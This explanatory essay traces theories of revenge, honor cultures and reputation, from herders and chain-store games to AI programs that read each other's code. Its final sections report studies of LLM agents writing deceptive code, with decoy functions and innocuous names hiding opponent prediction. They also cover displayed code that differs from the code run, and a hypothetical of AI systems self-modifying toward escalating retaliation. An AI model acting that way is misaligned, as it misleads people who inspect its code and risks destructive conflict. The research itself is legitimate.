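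Nowak and Gelfand's agents, like the animals in the hawk–dove game, follow rules and have no preferences. An honor agent fights a stronger opponent, as a vindictive person might, while a rational agent gives in. Several of the same researchers later worked on simulations that include opportunists, who cheat when they can and cooperate when they have to. Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues (2022) suggest that a society can keep a balance between opportunists and well-socialised people, and use this to explain why virtue and violence go together in honor cultures.

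### Feuds and limits on revenge

Thrasher and Handfield describe honor as the status of "not (yet) having been proven weak". This would explain why families in a feud take turns attacking. When one family kills a member of another, only the victim's family has to prove itself. Once it retaliates, the first family has to do so. Since only one side has a reason to attack at a time, the violence can continue for generations without becoming a war. It also follows that most families in good standing need not be especially tough, since nobody has yet shown that they are weak.

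A family's reputation protects all its members, but the one who takes revenge bears most of the risk. Friedman and Singh's merchants had the same problem, and Thrasher and Handfield also think norms solve it. Among the Pathan tribes of Afghanistan, for example, every Pathan has a duty to shun a man who breaks the honor code. But researchers found little sign of such pressure to punish in the fishing communities that Sethi and Somanathan reviewed.

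Social pressure to take revenge makes it harder to infer what an avenger wants. Ethnographers report that some men take revenge reluctantly, to avoid shame. A man who kills to avoid ostracism may have no taste for revenge.

Honor norms can also lead a family to attack one of its own members, almost always a woman it believes has broken rules of chastity, to restore its standing. Thrasher and Handfield call this purification. The need to deter thieves can't explain these killings, although they too depend on what neighbours think of the family.

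Many societies limit how much revenge a victim may take. Fon and Parisi, in *Revenge and Retaliation*, show why this can help both sides. Each of two parties chooses a level of aggression between 0 and 1. A party that attacks at level *s* and suffers an attack at level *t* gets

*bs* − *at*²,

where *b* measures its benefit from attacking and *a* the harm that attacks do. Suppose *a* is 10, and *b* is 6 for the stronger party and 4 for the weaker. With no law or custom, each party gains by attacking more, whatever the other does. Both go to 1, and they end up with −4 and −6.

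Suppose custom allows the victim to do as much harm as the aggressor did, but no more. The stronger party chooses a level of 0.3, knowing that the victim will match it, and their payoffs are 0.9 and 0.3. Part of *b* may be a taste for aggression rather than a material gain. Even if *b* is entirely a taste for aggression, an eye for an eye reduces the material loss on each side from 10 to 0.9.

### Insulted students and the descendants of herders

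Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested the psychology behind the hypothesis in experiments published in 1996. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of the students as they walked down a narrow corridor and called each one an "asshole". The other students walked down the corridor undisturbed.

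In one experiment, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southern students and 33% in insulted northern students. Testosterone rose by 12% in the southerners and 6% in the northerners. In another experiment, a large man walked straight towards each student in a corridor too narrow for two. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way when he was about 108 inches away, while insulted southerners kept going until he was about 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to when northerners gave way.

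These students had almost nothing to gain from a reputation for toughness with a stranger at a northern university, so the results suggest that some of them had acquired a disposition toward revenge and were not simply calculating what it would be worth. But southerners who go to college in Michigan may not be typical. The experiments also measured readiness for a confrontation but did not test whether it deters anyone.

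In 2014, the economist Pauline Grosjean compared modern homicide rates in American counties with Scots-Irish settlement in the late 18th century. Counties that had more of these settlers have higher homicide rates among white offenders, but only in the South. The link is stronger where institutions were historically weak. The hypothesis explains this pattern better than a general tendency to violence among the settlers' descendants, which should also raise homicide rates in the North.

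The American South is only one region, with an unusual history. In *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern across the world. They measured how much historical ethnic groups had relied on herding, and found that herding societies were more likely to have developed a culture of honor and to consider violence morally appropriate. They then compared conflict among ethnolinguistic groups today and used globally representative surveys to study attitudes toward revenge.

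The revised version of *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, by Cao, Enke and colleagues, reports that herders' descendants experience more frequent civil and non-civil conflicts and are more likely to be involved in conflicts motivated by retaliation. These descendants also emphasize revenge more in present-day surveys and in historical folklore.

Conflict alone would be weak evidence, since herders often live on dry land and may fight over pasture and water for reasons unrelated to honor. The surveys and folklore are more useful because they concern attitudes to revenge, and they come closest of these findings to measuring preferences. But a person who says in a survey that he would take revenge may still be thinking of his reputation.

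### Other causes of violence

Other social scientists have explained southern violence by heat, poverty, inequality or the legacy of slavery. Nisbett and Cohen replied that these factors don't predict the pattern they found. The regional difference is concentrated among white men in rural areas and small towns, and in killings that grow out of arguments rather than robberies and other crimes. This is a good reply to the claim that heat or poverty makes people violent in general, but herding is less clearly the origin. When Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin re-examined homicide in the rural South in 2000, they found little support for the link with herding land.

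Weak law can't be the whole explanation either, because people can protect themselves without violence. In *Culture Clash*, Fouka and Schläpfer distinguish two kinds of reputation. In a culture of honor, a person's reputation is based on how he has punished people who wronged him, and anyone who fails to punish looks weak. In other groups, it is based on how well he has treated others, and people simply avoid dealing with cheats. Both kinds can sustain cooperation where no authority enforces it. Otto's *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* starts from evidence that societies enforce cooperation in very different ways, and studies when they rely on revenge and when they rely on reputation.

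Different standards for responding to cheats can cause trouble when two groups meet. A trader who refuses to deal again with someone who cheated him has behaved properly by his own group's standards, but he may look like an easy victim to people who judge one another by their revenge. When one of those people beats up a cheat to protect his name, the trader's group may conclude that the attacker is dangerous and should be avoided.

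Violence is a natural response to theft among herders because boycotting a thief doesn't protect a flock. A dishonest merchant has to find someone willing to trade with him, but a thief can take sheep without the owner's consent.

It is also unclear whether honor reduces violence. Windzio and Baier (2023), in *Honor in the Wild*, studied violence in schools with Maynard Smith and Price's model in mind. They argue that a student's own commitment to honor and its prevalence around him both increase violence, but that his own commitment makes less difference where honor is widespread, because fighting is riskier when everyone hits back. A reputation for revenge may therefore protect a student even though the school would be safer if nobody needed one.

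### After the law arrives

Nowak and Gelfand's simulation implies that reliable institutions eliminate honor agents, yet the South still has more of this violence long after the frontier closed. This may be because children learn attitudes from their parents, and these attitudes change more slowly than the courts. An honor culture can also outlast its original conditions because of how thieves choose their victims.

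Suppose thieves visit a village of 100 households and rob only people who won't fight back. A household loses 4 units from each theft and 1 unit a year from keeping up a reputation for toughness. If nobody fights back, a household that starts doing so avoids about a hundredth of the thefts, which is worthwhile only if the thieves come more than 25 times a year. If everyone fights back, a household that stops becomes the only target and suffers every theft. It is better off staying tough unless the thieves come less than once every four years.

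If police cut the number of visits from 30 a year to 3, the honor culture would therefore remain, although 3 visits a year could never have started one. Scientists call this kind of dependence on the past *hysteresis*. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* presents a formal model with this effect, in which everyone knows who is ready to fight. Fights are rare in its simulations, so most of the violent agents benefit from their reputation without having to fight.

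The assumption that everyone knows who is vengeful is a strong one. If people could earn a name for toughness only by fighting, they would have to pick some fights without any material need, and the reputation would be harder to maintain. A working court could then displace an honor culture more easily, provided that people used the court. People who take their own revenge have little reason to go to court, so an honor culture may also help keep the law weak.

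## Reputations for toughness built on a few vindictive types

The herder in an honor culture took revenge because neighbours who heard about it would leave him alone. But if they are sure that he cares only about his own gain, and know exactly how many of them are left to rob him, it isn't obvious why his past revenge should deter them. Game theorists studied this problem around 1980 with the example of a shop owner whose rivals know how he treated earlier rivals.

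### The chain-store paradox

In Reinhard Selten's game of 1978, a man owns a chain of shops in, say, 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different challenger decides whether to open a competing shop. If the challenger enters, the owner can give way and share the market, or fight a price war that hurts them both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the payoffs in letters, with *a* above 1 and *b* between 0 and 1. The examples below use *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5:

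| | Challenger | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | *a* = 2 |
| Challenger enters, owner gives way | *b* = 0.5 | 0 |
| Challenger enters, owner fights | *b* − 1 = −0.5 | −1 |

If there were only one town, a materialist owner would give way and the challenger would enter. With 20 towns, one might expect him to fight the first challenger to scare off the other 19.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains why this fails. In the last town the owner has no later challengers to deter, so he will give way whatever he did before, and the challenger enters. Fighting in the 19th town therefore gains him nothing, and the challenger there knows it. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first, so every challenger enters and the owner earns nothing.

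This argument requires a known last challenger. If there is always a good chance of another challenger, there is no final round to reason back from, and a materialist may fight to deter later ones. But Rasmusen points out that almost any conduct can then be an equilibrium, including giving way every time.

### Why one in a thousand is enough

Kreps and Wilson kept the known ending but made challengers slightly unsure about the owner's preferences. With a small probability, he prefers fighting to giving way, perhaps because he enjoys being tough. His subjective utility is then 0 from a price war and −1 from giving way. If he sees a challenger's entry as a wrong, he is vindictive in the sense used here. Challengers don't know which type he is, but they know what happened in all the earlier towns.

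Let *p* be the probability that the current challenger assigns to the owner being vindictive. If the challenger expects a fight with probability *f*, he earns *b* − *f* on average by entering, so he stays out when *f* > *b*. Only a vindictive owner fights in the last town, so the last challenger stays out if *p* > *b*.

Now suppose two challengers are left and *p* is below *b*. A materialist owner can't always fight, because the last challenger would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. The owner can't always give way either, because the last challenger would then take a fight as proof that an owner was vindictive, and a materialist could scare him off by fighting once.

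So he fights some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises *p* to *b* and leaves the last challenger undecided. If *f* is the probability that an owner of unknown type fights, then by Bayes' rule an owner who has just fought is vindictive with probability *p*/*f*. This must equal *b*, so *f* = *p*/*b*. The second-to-last challenger stays out if *f* > *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b*².

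Each additional round multiplies the threshold by *b* again. With *n* challengers left, including the current one, he stays out if

*p* > *b*ⁿ.

For *b* = 0.5 and ten challengers, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner is vindictive keeps the current challenger out.

The game has other equilibria, including some in which a fight makes the owner look less tough. Kreps and Wilson exclude these by assuming that fighting never lowers the probability that he is vindictive, which seems reasonable.

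Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same journal issue. They found that a firm facing several possible entrants may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because the resulting reputation deters others. Their models allow for a range of owner types, not just two.

### From fighting to giving way

Suppose one owner in ten is vindictive. If the owner has never given way, the 20 towns go as follows:

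| Challengers left | Chance that the owner is vindictive | What the challenger does | How often a materialist would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 10% | stays out | always |
| 4 | 10% | stays out | 78% |
| 3 | 10% | enters | 33% |
| 2 | 25%, after a fight | enters half the time | 33% |
| 1 | 50%, after a second fight | enters half the time | never |

If the second-to-last challenger stays out, the last one learns nothing new. He still thinks there is a 25% chance that the owner is vindictive, so he enters.

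A materialist fights early on to protect his future payoffs. If the first challenger entered by mistake, giving way would raise the owner's payoff in that town by 1, but it would also reveal that he was a materialist, and he would lose the 2 he expects from each of the next 16 towns. With three challengers left, a fight still lowers his payoff by 1, but it now gives him only an even chance of gaining 2 by keeping the next challenger out. His expected gain equals his loss, so he is willing either to fight or to give way. In the last town he has no reason to fight.

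Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that a single surrender destroys a reputation in their model, and that this makes the reputation more valuable. If one surrender only slightly damaged it, its owner would have less reason to avoid surrendering.

He also needs some patience. Suppose he values each round at a fraction ρ of the one before. At most, a fight keeps out every later challenger, which is worth *a*ρ + *a*ρ² + …, or *a*ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is below 1/(*a* + 1), here one third, this is less than the 1 he gives up by fighting. A materialist that impatient gives way at the first challenge, so challengers stay out only if *p* is above *b*.

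### When the challenger may be tough too

In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the same owner and challenger meet repeatedly, and neither knows whether the other is tough. A tough challenger gains from entering even if the owner fights. A materialist challenger may now keep entering at a loss so that the owner will think he is tough and give way. Both sides can therefore go on fighting even though both would rather stop, as two feuding families might.

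Kreps and Wilson solved a version in which the two sides can give in at any moment. If the owner is tough with probability *p* and the challenger with probability *q*, they are evenly matched when

*q* = *p*^(*b*/((1 − *b*)*a*)).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the exponent is one half, so *q* is the square root of *p*. An owner with a 4% chance of being tough is evenly matched with a challenger with a 20% chance. The owner needs less of a reputation because winning is worth twice what he loses by fighting, while the challenger's gains and losses are equal.

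In an even match, materialists on both sides expect to earn nothing, because what they lose by fighting cancels what they might win. Each gives in with a small probability at every moment. So a reputation that would deter a long series of strangers may be worth nothing against one determined neighbour. But if the challenger's chance of being tough is only 10%, he backs down at the start half the time, and a materialist owner can expect half of what he would earn if nobody ever challenged him.

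This kind of war requires both parties to expect later rounds in which a reputation for toughness would help them. A challenger who plays only once has little reason to pretend to be tough, and Kreps and Wilson found that materialists among the early challengers nearly always stay out.

### A floor for patient owners

In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended this reasoning to a much wider class of games. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) explains that they fix the behaviour of at least one type of patient player in their models and derive bounds on what a strategic player can earn. In the chain-store game without a last round, we can work out such a bound from how challengers' beliefs change.

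A challenger enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. If the owner then fights, the probability that the owner is vindictive rises by a factor of at least 1/*b*. With *b* = 0.5, it at least doubles. Nine doublings take the probability from one in a thousand to more than one half, and after that nobody enters. A materialist who fights every challenger therefore fights at most nine times, whatever challengers expect materialists to do.

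Let *m* be this maximum number of fights. In the worst case they all come at the beginning, so his average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, is at least

ρᵐ·*a* − (1 − ρᵐ).

For *m* = 9 and *a* = 2, the bound is 0.16 if ρ is 0.9 and 1.74 if ρ is 0.99. As the owner becomes more patient, the bound approaches 2, the payoff he would earn if he could publicly commit to fighting everyone. The share of vindictive owners affects only *m*, so making them rarer delays his success but doesn't lower the payoff he eventually reaches.

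### Why a false reputation fades

In the models so far, everyone has an accurate record of what the owner did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies reputations when others observe a player's conduct with error. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) describes the result for online auctions, where the reputation is for cooperating. A self-interested player cheats occasionally because the noise prevents anyone from being sure that he did, but in the long run his cheating almost surely reveals that he is self-interested.

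The same could happen to a reputation for toughness. Suppose challengers hear that the owner gave way after 10% of the challenges he fought and 80% of those in which he gave way. A vindictive owner, who always fights, is then reported to have given way 10% of the time, compared with 17% for a materialist who gives way once in ten challenges.

If challengers are 99% sure that a self-interested player is vindictive, one bad report lowers this only to about 98.3%, so he can give way now and then with little damage to his reputation. But over several hundred challenges, anyone who keeps count can tell that about 17% of the reports on him are bad, when a vindictive player would get about 10%. He could avoid exposure by always fighting, but if challengers were certain that he would, they would blame every bad report on error, and he would have no reason to go on fighting.

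This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's bound because exposure can take so long that it hardly affects a patient player's average payoff. The result also depends on a steady supply of evidence. In the chain-store game, an owner whose reputation deters every challenger is never tested, so his reputation would fade only if some challengers entered anyway.

### Who gains from the uncertainty

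A materialist with a false reputation for toughness is like the farmer who learned to scowl, except that he must actually fight if someone challenges him early on.

To compare the two types, suppose that a price war lowers a vindictive owner's material payoff by 1 as well, and that his satisfaction makes up for it only in subjective terms. With 20 towns and one owner in ten vindictive, the expected material payoffs are:

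| | Challengers know his type | Challengers don't know his type |
|---|---|---|
| Materialist owner | 0 | 34 |
| Vindictive owner | 40 | 33.25 |

The materialist would earn nothing without the vindictive minority. A vindictive owner would do better if everyone knew he was vindictive, because he would then keep out all 20 challengers without a fight.

When types are hidden, the difference in payoff between materialist and vindictive owners comes entirely from the last town. Until then, a materialist does at least as well by fighting as by giving way, so a vindictive owner loses nothing by fighting every time. In the last town, the materialist gives way and the vindictive owner fights. An owner who has always fought still meets a challenger there three times out of four, so the vindictive owner ends up 0.75 worse off on average.

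That is only about 2% of what they earn, but selection would still act on it. As long as fewer than half of owners are vindictive, the vindictive owners earn less than materialists and their share falls. Deterrence would decline much more slowly than that share, because each halving of the share lets in only one more challenger. If one owner in a thousand were vindictive, 11 of the 20 challengers would still stay out for certain, and at one in a million only the first would.

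In this model, a few vindictive people can protect many materialists for a long time, but the model doesn't explain why the vindictive few would survive. Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get any result from such games by choosing the right small uncertainty, and wrote of that choice that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

### Where the few might come from

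*Trust and Betrayals* questions whether reasonable payoff functions could produce types committed to fixed behaviour. In its model, every type of the patient player is tempted to betray trust, and the paper studies how such players build reputations and then exploit them. A vindictive preference is perhaps more plausible than a rigid rule, because someone who enjoys revenge isn't tempted to let the matter drop.

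The effect may not require any vindictive owners. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that it can appear even when every challenger knows the owner is a materialist, as long as they aren't sure the others know it. Each may then stay out because he expects the owner to fight to deter later challengers who might still be in doubt. This might protect an owner for a while, but open conversation among the challengers could end it.

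Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, let evolution determine the types instead. They started from the model in Abreu and Gul (2000), *Bargaining and Reputation*, where some obstinate bargainers never move from their first demand. Others can pretend to be obstinate, so each side waits for the other to give in. Levin (2006), in his notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares this to a war of attrition, which also describes the contest between Kreps and Wilson's owner and a possibly tough challenger.

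Abreu and Sethi added one assumption, that rational players incur a penalty for their more sophisticated behaviour. They found that however small this penalty is, a stable population must include some obstinate players, and that stability limits which obstinate types can coexist and in what proportions.

If thinking did not lower payoffs, a rational bargainer would never do worse than an obstinate one, because he could always copy the obstinate one's behavior. But suppose that thinking lowers each person's payoff by 0.01, that everyone is rational, and that any two people immediately divide a cake of size 1 in half. Each earns 0.49. A newcomer who insists on half without thinking earns 0.50, so his type spreads.

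Thinking helps against an obstinate opponent. Two people who each insist on 60% of the cake never agree and get nothing, while a person who knows when to give in can at least take the remaining 40%. In a stable mixture, the payoff gained through flexibility equals the payoff lost to thinking. Friedman and Singh used the same equal-payoff condition for their merchants.

Evolution still leaves many outcomes possible. Friedman and Singh point out that Abreu and Sethi's model has a continuum of equilibria of this kind. In their 2001 draft, Abreu and Sethi reported that stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to delays that waste the entire cake. Obstinate players are most common near these extremes, where bargainers waste almost nothing or almost everything.

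The same mechanism probably would not save a rare vindictive shop owner. In the example with 20 towns, knowing when to stop fighting is worth 0.75 to a materialist, so thinking would have to lower his payoff by more than that before the vindictive type could catch up. If nobody were vindictive, the owners who avoided the effort of thinking could just as well be people who always gave way. Obstinate bargainers aren't necessarily vindictive either, since someone who insists on half a cake may wish no harm to anyone.

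Once vindictive owners made up more than half of the population, even a tiny cost could tip selection in their favour, because no challenger would enter on purpose and materialists would get almost no use out of their flexibility. As in several earlier models, the hard part is explaining how vindictive owners became that common.

### Imitation in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the bargaining model in laboratory experiments by introducing obstinate types into the game. Participants imitated these types, and the results broadly agreed with the theory. The researchers also found people of a complementary type, who made concessions in their opening demands.

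The experiments support the step all these models rely on, that flexible people will copy inflexible ones when others can't tell them apart. But the experimenters supplied the obstinate types, so the results don't show whether such types would survive. The experiments also tested stubbornness over a share of money rather than revenge. Someone who holds out for a larger share gains if the other side gives in, whereas a vindictive owner who fights the last challenger has nothing material to gain.

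## AI agents that can read each other's code

A computer program can read another program's source code before it acts, whereas Kreps and Wilson's challengers could only guess at the shop owner's type from his record. Reading the code is about as close to perfect observability as any of these models get. Game theorists call the study of such encounters *open-source game theory*. Each player (a person, a firm or an AI agent) submits a program, which receives the other programs' code as input and then chooses an action for its owner.

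### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a program that compares the other player's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both players earn 2 if they both submit this program. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

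The same trick supports many other outcomes. Suppose every player submits a program that plays an agreed part if all the code matches, and otherwise holds whoever deviated to the lowest payoff the others can impose. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least that payoff.

In the small ultimatum game, the proposer offers either 1 or 0.1 from a cake of 2. The responder can hold the proposer to 0 by rejecting everything, and the proposer can hold the responder to 0.1 by making the unfair offer. Fair and unfair offers can therefore both be program equilibria. So can a wasteful arrangement in which the responder randomly rejects half of all fair offers and both sides average 0.5. The responder wouldn't gain by submitting a program that accepted more fair offers, because the proposer's program would detect the change and offer 0.1.

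### Recognising cooperation in unfamiliar code

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a program which cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one added comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two firms that wrote such programs separately would almost never cooperate.

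In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their basic program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A defector can't exploit this program, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate.

Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists and both programs find it. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can only search for proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is high enough.

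Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used simulation instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting action. Without ε, two of these programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends after 20 runs on average, when one program cooperates outright and all the earlier ones copy it. A program that always defected would earn only 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average against Oesterheld's program.

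In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld later showed that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note that simulation has the further advantage of treating two programs the same if they act the same.

### Punishment without a taste for revenge

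In the preference models, an observer learns what someone wants and works out what she will do. Someone who reads a program's code learns its whole strategy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A vindictive responder rejects an unfair offer because she enjoys punishing the proposer, whereas a program rejects it because its code contains that instruction. Someone who cares only about her own material payoff could have written that code.

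Shops do something similar when they promise to match any competitor's price, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as an everyday example of conditional commitment. A rival who reads the promise can see that a price cut would win few customers, so the promise can deter the cut even if the shop bears the rival no ill will.

Code can be vindictive whatever its owner wants, in the sense that it punishes a wrong at a material loss. If proposers' programs read responders' code and make the most profitable offer against it, vindictive code spreads, as vindictive preferences did when proposers could see them.

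Selection here acts on strategies, which brings back the problem of drift. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of eight programs that read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Successful programs became more common according to Taylor and Jonker's equations. Every random starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation.

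In some runs only a proof-searching program survived. In most, it coexisted with an unconditional cooperator and a program called TitForTatBot. All three earn 2 from one another, so selection doesn't hold their shares in place, as it didn't for doves and retaliators. If unconditional cooperators drift above two thirds of the population, a program that always defects earns more than 2 and can invade. Another program in the set exploits TitForTatBot but not the proof-searcher, so full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the proof-searcher's share is at least one ninth.

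Duclaux and colleagues also varied transparency, or how much the programs could learn about each other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. In the version where signals reflect behaviour, and with a required confidence of 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Like the strict cooperators of Dekel and colleagues, programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

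### When both sides are firm

Vindictive code helped responders in the ultimatum game because the proposers' programs adapted to it. But a proposer's code can also offer 0.1 whatever the responder's code contains. A vindictive responder will reject that offer, and both will get nothing.

Suppose each side has two kinds of program. A firm proposer always offers 0.1, while a flexible one makes the best offer against the responder's code. A firm responder always rejects 0.1, while a flexible one accepts it if the proposer's code rules out anything better. When both are flexible, each program's choice depends on the other's, so suppose they end up with the fair offer half the time. The average payoffs, with the proposer's first, are:

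| | Flexible responder | Firm responder |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible proposer** | 1.45 and 0.55 | 1 and 1 |
| **Firm proposer** | 1.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 |

If proposers' and responders' programs evolve separately, firm proposers do better than flexible ones when fewer than about 31% of responders are firm. Firm responders do better than flexible ones when fewer than about 82% of proposers are firm. The stable outcomes are a population with firm proposers and flexible responders, where every offer is unfair, and one with flexible proposers and firm responders, where every offer is fair.

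Whether the population moves towards fair or unfair offers depends on where it starts. If half of each side is firm, firm proposers earn 0.95 and flexible ones 1.23, while firm responders earn 0.50 and flexible ones 0.33. The population therefore moves towards fair offers, although at first a quarter of all games leave both players with nothing. If 90% of proposers and 10% of responders are firm, it moves towards unfair offers.

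Each side benefits from committing before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the danger this creates for agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such agents adjust to any commitment they have learned about, so each has a reason to commit before learning about the others. He compares this to the game of chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both drivers do so before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

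In one of his examples, two AI systems rewrite themselves to retaliate heavily against anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, which leads to all-out war. In ultimatum game terms, if the cake has size 2 and one side insists on 1.1 while the other insists on 1, a dispute over 0.1 destroys the whole cake.

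One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo answers that the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight damaging battles. He replies that an AI system could make a lasting commitment just by altering its code, that others would believe this commitment more readily than a person's, and that concern for reputation might restrain the system less. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

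*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, an update reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument but kept a narrower claim, that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

A program might still deter unfair offers if it punishes them more mildly, by sometimes accepting them. Suppose two agents are dividing a cake of size 2, and the responder's program accepts an offer of 0.1 half the time. A flexible proposer would average 0.95 by making that offer, so he still prefers an equal split, which gives him 1. Against a firm proposer, the responder averages 0.05 instead of nothing. Her program therefore does better than one that always rejects, at least while some proposers are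 firm. In the dispute over 0.1, the side that insists on 1 could accept 0.9 nine times out of ten. The other side would then average 0.99 by demanding 1.1, which is still less than an equal split, but the two would lose only a tenth of the cake on average.

Programs are well suited to this kind of threat because their code can specify an exact probability of rejection that the other side can read. Someone who enjoys revenge more than she values 0.1 will instead reject the offer every time.

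### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, open-source game theory dealt mostly with a few programs that researchers wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write the programs instead.

The researchers first tested whether models could predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

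Agents based on another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python. The new program played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so cooperatively, without deceiving or harming their opponents, and a third group could mislead opponents whenever it helped. They played either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and gain a point for each coin they take. Taking a coin of the opponent's colour also makes the opponent lose two points.

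Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how a population with equal numbers of the three types would evolve:

| Game | Types that could last |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Score-maximisers only |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperative agents or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix |

None of the instructions mentioned revenge, but in the prisoner's dilemma, agents soon settled on versions of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. These programs punish defection, which supports the idea that an agent can punish even when its only goal is a high score.

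The results are weaker evidence about the effect of reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, when they relied more on how the opponent had played. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game between strangers without reading any code. Also, the evolving types were sets of instructions, so the calculation doesn't test whether a particular vindictive program could resist a newcomer.

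In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. Although the two players' programs came from separate runs of the model, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. This looks much more robust than cooperation that requires identical code, but similarity may not explain the result, because the programs could also see the history of play and the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback.

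*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also treats language models as approximate interpreters of one another's code. But reading code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

Agents can also write code that misleads its readers. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while presenting its program as a simple rule for chasing coins. It planned to include a decoy function and give harmless-sounding names to the parts that did the predicting. The finished program omitted the decoy but did simulate the opponent's next move. Overall, deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

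### The code shown and the code run

All these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's model, both players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs the same files it compares. But he notes that this computer may not have the authority to carry out the programs' chosen actions. In that case, an owner could submit vindictive code and then ignore its instruction to retaliate.

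Duclaux and colleagues studied games in which each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They proved that, leaving aside players who choose programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without code-reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

Fair offers could still survive in the ultimatum game, as they could when preferences were hidden. But a responder could display vindictive code while running code that accepts every offer. Such mimics would spread until proposers had reason to stop trusting displayed code.

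A trusted third party could prevent this by running both programs, or secure hardware could issue a signed report of which program it had loaded. Either guarantee would have to hold until it was time to retaliate, because an owner who could replace the program after a theft would have the same reason as a materialist farmer not to retaliate. The report would also have to cover any instructions the program fetched from elsewhere while running.

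An agent can also reconstruct another program's code from its behaviour. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests how useful this is by giving a challenger no code, reconstructed code or the real source code when it plays against a fixed program. Reconstruction seems least reliable when a threat works, because nobody provokes the program and its response is never observed.

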